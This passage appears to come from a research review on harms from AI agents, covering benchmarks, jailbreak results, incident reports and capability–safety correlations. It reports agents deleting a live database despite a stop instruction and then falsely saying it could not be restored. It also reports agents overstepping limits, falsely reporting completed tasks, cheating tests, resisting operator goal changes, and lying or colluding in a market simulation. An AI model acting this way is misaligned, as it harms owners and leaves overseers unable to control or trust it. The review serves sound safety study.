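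The study shows that ordinary-looking requests can lead to severe harm, but these percentages don't measure how often an agent will cause harm in normal use. The rates after the search are high because the system kept looking for wordings that worked, and the zero rate beforehand is also a result of selection. Jones and colleagues also tested 117 confirmed wordings three times on each of seven other agents. Depending on the agent, between 35% and 54% of the wordings caused harm at least once.

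Jones and colleagues also separate this behaviour from simple mistakes. An agent that means to save a file but clicks "Delete" has made a mistake. An agent that decides its task requires changing the login settings for the whole machine, and changes them, has acted deliberately, although the user never intended it. To distinguish the two, they read the agent's written reasoning for signs that it planned the harmful step. They concede that this reasoning may not reflect what drove the agent. One of their agents, OpenAI's Operator, writes no reasoning at all, so they had to infer its intention from its actions.

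Jones and colleagues argue that greater capability should eliminate simple mistakes but may not eliminate deliberate overreach. The login case is hard to classify because, by their own account, the agent misread a subtle ambiguity as a requirement, and a better reader might have noticed it. Mistakes and overreach can do the same harm to the machine's owner, and backups would help with both, but the distinction matters for prevention. More accurate clicking would prevent the deleted file, but it would also help an agent that has planned a harmful step carry it out more reliably.

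### How far agents hold consequential permissions

An agent can do this kind of damage only if it has tools that change things. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 and published through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein divided them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it and tools that act, for example by editing a file or sending money.

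Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over those 16 months. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools, such as ones that control a web browser. These are hard to restrict because the same tool that fills in a harmless form can also submit a payment.

Downloads are only a rough measure of use because they count installations, and Stein assumes that each installation uses every tool in the package once. An action tool that nobody uses still adds to the total. The study also doesn't cover private tools inside banks and hospitals, so it may miss some of the most consequential permissions.

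Stein rated each tool in the public data by the stakes of the occupation it supports, using a survey of US workers about how much their decisions affect other people, money or reputations. Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations, but high-stakes financial jobs had far more of them than expected from the overall pattern. The number of published packages that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Many of these packages handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer can be impossible to reverse.

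The public tools for medicine are more limited. They typically help with subtasks such as processing images and don't authorise prescriptions, although Stein found some for managing medication. An error in processing an image can still lead to the wrong treatment, but a clinician has to act on the result first and may notice the error.

Rating a tool by occupation can underestimate its stakes. Systems administration is rated medium-stakes, yet an agent with administrator access can delete a company's database. Human oversight may limit the damage. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents typically allowed at most ten steps before a person intervened, though an agent can delete a database in fewer than ten.

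### What went wrong in real incidents

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders called SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He said publicly that he had told the agent to make no more changes. It still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he was able to.

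The first failure was in adherence to context, since the agent ignored a direct instruction. The second was in grounding, since its claim about the backup was false. The main missing safeguard was a barrier between the agent and live data, because nothing in the system enforced the instruction to stop. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, later promised to separate development databases from live ones automatically. The data could be restored, but the loss might have become permanent if Lemkin had believed the agent.

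A 2026 incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's August technical report, cited by Lee and colleagues, agents trained to be persistent rarely gave up and increasingly used out-of-bounds methods on tasks they could not solve. The same fault, over-persistence, appeared in tests when agents faced a locked folder or a missing signature. It would have helped to give the agents an acceptable way to end an impossible task and to set limits they could not get around.

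*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a third case, from a live laboratory trial. For two weeks, 20 researchers, some of whom were trying to make the agents fail, interacted with agents that had their own email accounts and could run commands on a server. One agent was asked to keep information confidential but had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its entire email client. It did not properly check that the information was gone. A tool for deleting a single email would have removed the obstacle, and a confirmation step could have stopped the agent from disabling the client.

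In several other cases in that trial, agents reported completing a task when the system's state showed they had not. An owner who believes an agent has deleted a secret has no reason to look for it, so the secret stays exposed.

Larger incidents have occurred outside the laboratory. Stein notes that agents in commercial use have deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records by mistake, and attributes these incidents to tools that allowed irreversible actions. An operator can restore a deleted database from a backup but cannot undo the disclosure of a medical record, which is one reason why a low error rate may be acceptable for an agent that edits files and unacceptable for one that shares patient data.

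### How well simulated failures predict real losses

Simulations seem to predict what kinds of failure occur better than how often they occur or how much harm they cause. The Replit agent's disregard for an instruction and its later false report resemble the simulated status update. The OpenAI incident resembles the tests with impossible tasks, but Lee and colleagues partly modelled their test on that incident, so the resemblance is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

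Failure rates on benchmarks don't show how often agents fail in ordinary work, because testers fill benchmarks with difficult situations. Every SABench task contains a trap, and agents made an unauthorised write in 8.4% of runs on the unambiguous tasks. If 2% of a company's requests contained a similar trap, and the other requests led to no unauthorised writes, an agent would make one in about 17 of every 10,000 requests. If 20% contained a trap, the rate would be ten times that. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how common such traps are in ordinary work.

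Real workplaces also have safeguards that simulations leave out. In Lee and colleagues' scenarios, every approver is away until the task ends, while a real manager might answer a message within minutes. A bank may query an unusual payment. But simulated tests may also underestimate harm, because each run starts with fresh data and ends soon after the agent stops. A wrong figure in a real company's accounts can remain for months and affect later decisions. Many companies also use agents built on the same few models, so one flaw could cause losses at all of them at once, a risk that Stein raises for finance.

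Reports of real incidents can't fill the gap on their own. They rarely include the number of similar tasks that agents completed without trouble, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from them. Dramatic losses also attract more attention than small ones, and companies have reasons not to disclose either.

An operator can get a better estimate by running an agent on real requests with its write access switched off, then having staff compare the changes it proposes with the ones they make themselves. This shows how often the agent would act on an error in that company's mix of work. The operator can use records of past mistakes to roughly estimate how many such actions staff would catch or reverse, though staff may check an agent's work less carefully than a colleague's.

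Even this method would probably miss a loss that occurs once in 200,000 requests. Limiting the size of such a rare loss helps the operator more than trying to measure its probability. If the shop's agent can't pay out more than $1,000 without a person's approval, the shop doesn't need to know exactly how often the agent mistakes a draft for an approved invoice.

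## Whether more capable agents do more or less harm

A more capable agent would mistake a draft invoice for an approved one less often. It would also be better at getting a false invoice past the shop's checks if a user asked it to or it had come to pursue the wrong goal itself.

*Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates two sources of danger. *Harms from incompetence* come from AI systems that are bad at some task, and *harms from misdirected competence* come from systems that are good at one. Reducing one kind can increase the other. A model that invents fewer facts spreads less misinformation, but people who worry about AI systems escaping human control may object that it is more competent and no safer in its aims. A model that better understands its own situation might also be better at hiding its aims or deliberately doing badly on a test.

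Some arithmetic shows when each effect wins. Let b be the share of tasks in which the agent works toward a harmful goal, whether its own or its user's, and let s be its success rate. If failing at an ordinary task costs m on average and succeeding at a harmful one costs H, then

expected loss per task = (1 − b)(1 − s)m + b·s·H.

Suppose one task in 1,000 has a harmful goal, a failed ordinary task costs $50, and a successful harmful task costs $20,000. Raising the success rate on both kinds of task from 80% to 95% cuts the expected loss per task from about $26 to $21.50. If a successful harmful task costs $100,000 instead, the same improvement raises the expected loss from about $90 to $97.50. The improvement lowers the expected loss only if a successful harmful task costs less than about $50,000.

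The formula assumes that b stays the same as the agent improves. If the better agent also refused half of the harmful tasks, the $97.50 would fall to about $50. How often a model pursues harmful goals therefore matters as much as how well it works, and most of the evidence below is about whether more capable models pursue them more or less often.

### Persistence helps good and bad goals alike

An agent that drifts can be persuaded to abandon a good goal, as the simulated investment fund showed, but drift can also interrupt its pursuit of a bad one. Menon and colleagues point out that the risk from deception and manipulation is currently limited because agents can't hold a goal over a long run. An agent that resists drift would remove that limit and might also resist correction by the people responsible for it.

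One of their experiments shows how hard it is to separate the two. An agent managed the fund for profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers rewrote its system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. This steadiness would look admirable if the new goal had come from an intruder, but it came from the operator. GPT-5.1 both resisted pressure from clients and switched goals when its instructions changed. Operators need an agent that can tell who is entitled to change its goal, and a drift score alone doesn't measure that.

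### Harmful tasks also take skill

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) is an early test of what agents do when the user's goal is harmful. It has 110 basic tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime, and variations bring the total to 440. Each task requires two to eight tools, usually in a particular order. The *harm score* is the share of a task's criteria that the agent meets, so an agent can score low either by refusing the task or by doing it badly.

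To tell these apart, the researchers wrote a harmless version of each task, on the same topic and with similar steps. They also repeated the harmful tasks with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass a model's safety training.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, direct request | 48.9% | 85.2% |
| Harm score, direct request | 48.4% | 13.5% |
| Refusals, with jailbreak | 13.6% | 16.7% |
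| Harm score, with jailbreak | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| Harm score with jailbreak, leaving out refusals | 84.2% | 81.9% |
| Score on harmless twins, leaving out refusals | 89.9% | 82% |

Once the jailbreak had overcome its refusals, Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed almost as well on the harmful tasks as on the harmless ones, so only its refusals had kept its harm score down.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, did worse than GPT-4o on the harmful tasks. It invented arguments for its tool calls more often and recovered less well from the resulting errors. It also called tools in parallel when one depended on the other's result, and sometimes made one call where the task needed several. These are ordinary tool-use failures, so fixing them to help the model process refunds would also have made it more useful to a fraudster.

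The models are from 2024 or earlier, so their refusal rates are weak evidence about current agents. The tools were simple imitations, which made the tasks easier than real crimes. The problem with the score remains, though. Suppose one model refuses half of the harmful tasks and completes the rest, while another refuses none and fails at half. Both have a harm score of 50%, but better tool use would make only the second model more dangerous.

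### The audit of safety benchmarks

A safety score is hard to compare with capability if it rises when a model is merely incompetent. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined this problem on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They measured capability by combining scores on MMLU and GPQA, two tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then calculated the correlation between the models' capability ranking and their rankings on several kinds of safety. A correlation of +1 means the two rankings have the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no relation.

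*Misalignment safety* was how often a model avoided blackmail or leaking information in 100 decisions in fictional scenarios. *Jailbreak safety* came from 50 forbidden requests, each tried with three jailbreaks. For comparison, the researchers measured success on 40 of τ²-bench's retail tasks. They later added newer models to the two safety tests. The brackets in the table give the number of models, followed by a 95% interval where the paper reports one.

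| Capability against | Original models | With newer models added |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | +0.60 (20) | Not measured again |
| Misalignment safety | −0.44 (21; −0.85 to +0.09) | −0.16 (40; −0.54 to +0.22) |
| Jailbreak safety | +0.08 (21) | +0.34 (41; +0.03 to +0.60) |

Among the original models, the more capable ones tended to blackmail and leak more. This relation was much weaker across all 40 models, and the correlation was +0.07 among the 19 new ones alone. By contrast, the more capable models in the larger set were somewhat better at resisting jailbreaks. Neither change between the two sets is statistically clear. The correlation for misalignment rose by 0.27, with an interval from −0.25 to +0.78.

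A strong correlation in a small sample of models can easily be due to chance. Early in their project, Wang and colleagues found that, among seven models, those that did well on a safety benchmark for recognizing harmless behaviour did badly on another one, AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Measuring a correlation near zero to within 0.1 either way would take nearly 400 models, and even that assumes the models are independent of one another.

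The audit gives firmer evidence that the more knowledgeable models tended to do better at customer service but did not tend to behave better. Across the 20 models with both measurements, capability had a correlation of +0.60 with task success and −0.41 with misalignment safety, and the interval for the difference is far from zero. However, the conduct test has only two fictional scenarios, and the models' scores on the two agreed only moderately.

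The safety benchmarks also gave conflicting results about which models were safe. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest of the 18 models on GPQA, had the best AgentHarm safety score, at 0.89. But it was among the worst at resisting instructions hidden in tool results, and it judged 96% of records of harmless behaviour to be unsafe. AgentHarm reports that Llama 3.1 models often struggled to write valid tool calls, and fewer than 40% of this model's replies on the hidden-instruction test were valid. Its AgentHarm score may therefore partly reflect an inability to do the harmful tasks.

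After adjusting for capability, AgentHarm scores correlated strongly with jailbreak safety (+0.72). Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so this suggests that AgentHarm measures something real, at least for models that can use the tools. It doesn't show that the score covers other dangers, and AgentHarm's correlation with misalignment safety was only +0.13.

### Developer and date can create a false pattern

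Models from one developer tend to share training methods, so a difference in safety that comes from training can look like an effect of capability. In an invented example, two developers have three models each. The first spends heavily on safety training, and its models have capability scores of 60, 70 and 80 and behave safely 95%, 93% and 91% of the time. The second spends little, and its models score 30, 40 and 50 and behave safely 70%, 68% and 66% of the time. Within each developer, the more capable models are less safe, but across all six models the Spearman rank correlation between capability and safety is +0.54.

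Wang and colleagues' larger set has something of this problem. Six developers had at least four models each:

| Developer | Models | Capability and misalignment safety | Capability and jailbreak safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |

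OpenAI's and Anthropic's more capable models were safer on both measures, while Mistral's more capable models were less safe on both. Four models would fall in perfect reverse order by chance about 4% of the time, so no single row is strong evidence. Among models of roughly equal capability, o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of decisions, Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. A developer's training choices seem to matter more than a model's capability, but the audit can't prove this because developers also differ in ways the two knowledge tests don't measure.

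Release date causes a similar difficulty. Newer models are usually more capable and have usually had more recent safety training. If that training improved every year, capability and safety would rise together even if capability did nothing for safety. The audit's newer models showed no sign of the negative relation seen in the older ones, which would fit such an improvement. Wang and colleagues found that a different mix of developers did not explain the change by itself, but they don't claim that release date does. They planned each round of testing after seeing the last, and they treat all the results as exploratory.

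A better test would compare versions of one model that have the same safety training and differ only in capability. Developers could run it, but outsiders rarely have access to such versions.

### Accidents or wrong goals

If capable agents do cause harm, it matters whether they do so by accident or by consistently pursuing the wrong thing. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this by running the same task many times. They split a model's error into two parts:

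error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. *Error incoherence* is variance divided by total error. At 0, the model makes the same error every time, and at 1, its errors have no consistent direction.

Suppose the right refund is $100. Agent A always pays $120. Its squared error is 400, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0. Agent B pays $80 half the time and $120 the other half. Its squared error is also 400, but its average payment is correct, so the error is all variance and its incoherence is 1. Agent C pays $100 half the time and $120 the other half. Its average payment is $110, so its squared bias and variance are both 100 and its incoherence is 0.5.

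The researchers mostly used versions of this formula suited to multiple-choice questions and software tests, and usually ran at least 30 attempts per question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Errors were more incoherent on questions that took longer reasoning or more actions. Long reasoning is often a sign of a hard question, so they also compared attempts at the same question. The attempts with longer reasoning were considerably more incoherent, though about as accurate. But giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in most cases. Long reasoning may therefore be a sign that a model is struggling rather than the cause of its incoherent errors.

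Model size had mixed effects on how coherent errors were. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more coherent on easy questions, but stayed equally coherent or became less so on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward a target. Larger versions ended up closer to the target, but bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

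From this they infer that advanced AI systems working on complex tasks will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The difference matters because repeated runs can correct random errors. If an agent gets a refund wrong at random 10% of the time, running it three times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate to 3% or less. If it always gets a certain kind of refund wrong, all three runs will produce the same wrong amount. The researchers note that repetition is also little help when an action is irreversible, such as deleting a database.

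Hägele and colleagues themselves point out the most serious of several weaknesses in this inference. A model's bias can come from failing to learn what its training rewarded, or from training that rewarded the wrong thing. They believe the second problem was not significant in their tasks, because multiple-choice questions have right answers and training on those answers rewards the intended behaviour. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as models improve. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the situation in which a model is most likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The researchers likewise conclude that badly specified goals deserve more attention.

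Agents' cheating is consistent enough to look much more like bias than random scatter. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

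Varied results also don't prove that an agent lacks a goal. An agent that wanted to hide its mistakes might delete a log in one run and write a false report in another. A measure based on outcomes would count this as variance, even though both actions served the same goal.

Finally, incoherence is a share of the error, not an amount of harm. If Agent C improved so that it paid $95 half the time and $105 the other half, customers would be better off because its squared error would fall from 200 to 25, even though its incoherence would rise from 0.5 to 1. A small consistent part of an agent's behaviour could also do most of the damage if it were aimed at something valuable.

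### Misconduct in a simulated market

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) looked for misconduct that agents had not been told to commit. The simulation typically has four agents, each running a vending-machine business at the same location for a year. Each starts with $500, sets its own prices and can email its rivals. The instructions tell the agents to make a profit and neither encourage nor forbid deception.

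Across 20 runs with 13 models, the agents sent one another 2,583 emails. A model judge and a program that checked claims against the simulator's records marked 12.6% as misconduct. About 65% of those contained false statements of fact and 21% involved collusion, such as a proposal to fix prices. The rest were manipulation or threats. The true rate may be higher, because in a check of 50 emails the judge marked only four of the seven that a person had marked as misconduct, based on a calculation from the published accuracy figures.

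Li and colleagues measured capability by ranking 12 of the models on the profit each made when running a business alone. This ranking had a correlation of −0.07 with the misconduct rate. Stronger agents were also no more likely to direct misconduct at weaker ones. With only 12 models, a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to +0.5 would fit the data, so the study rules out only a strong relation. Other factors made the misconduct rate vary widely, from 3.5% for one model to 38.1% for another. The rate differed more among models from the same developer than between the developers' averages, so a developer's reputation may be a poor guide to how a new model will behave.

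It is hard to tell whether the false statements came from incompetence or from misdirected competence. For 131 of them, there was a readable summary of the agent's reasoning, and the main judge found no clear intention to deceive in any. Many concerned payments that the agent could have looked up, and in 73% of those cases it had looked at its bank records within the previous simulated day. The agent may have had the right figure and not used it, which would be a grounding failure, or it may have lied without the motive appearing in the summary. If most were honest mistakes, the agents that were better at business would probably have made fewer of them, but there was no sign that they did.

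An agent's circumstances predicted misconduct better than its capability did. The odds that an email was misconduct were 1.65 times as high when the same rival had recently sent the agent such an email, and 1.58 times as high when the agent was low on stock. The low-stock result was weaker when other judges labelled the emails.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

The AI safety company Gray Swan tests much newer models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the benchmark's 25 scenarios, which span 11 environments, and reports that every variant of a scenario runs five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary. In one run,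 an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

The tracker gives some of these rates, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports the others:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
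| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Some of the strongest models cheated least. This fits the view that more capable agents do less harm, but it could equally come from how OpenAI and Anthropic train their models, since those two companies made all seven models with the lowest rates. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are roughly level on Epoch AI's capability index, yet Fable 5.2 cheated about five times as often. Date may matter too. Only months earlier, METR had found so much cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not settle on a time horizon for the model. The results for Astra and Sol come from different tests, so they don't measure a change, but they suggest that a developer can greatly reduce cheating while its models become more capable.

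A low rate may also mean that the grader missed some cheating. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to search agents' records for cheating in its own tests. The search can miss cases, so AISI treats the results as lower bounds. More capable agents might be better at cheating unnoticed, which would make them look safer than they are. Gray Swan's rates could have the same error.

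It is uncertain how far cheating on a test predicts harm elsewhere. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that it is a sign of worse problems where the stakes are higher. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 that gives this view some support, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. The tracker's percentages, like SABench's counts of unauthorised writes, don't measure the damage done.
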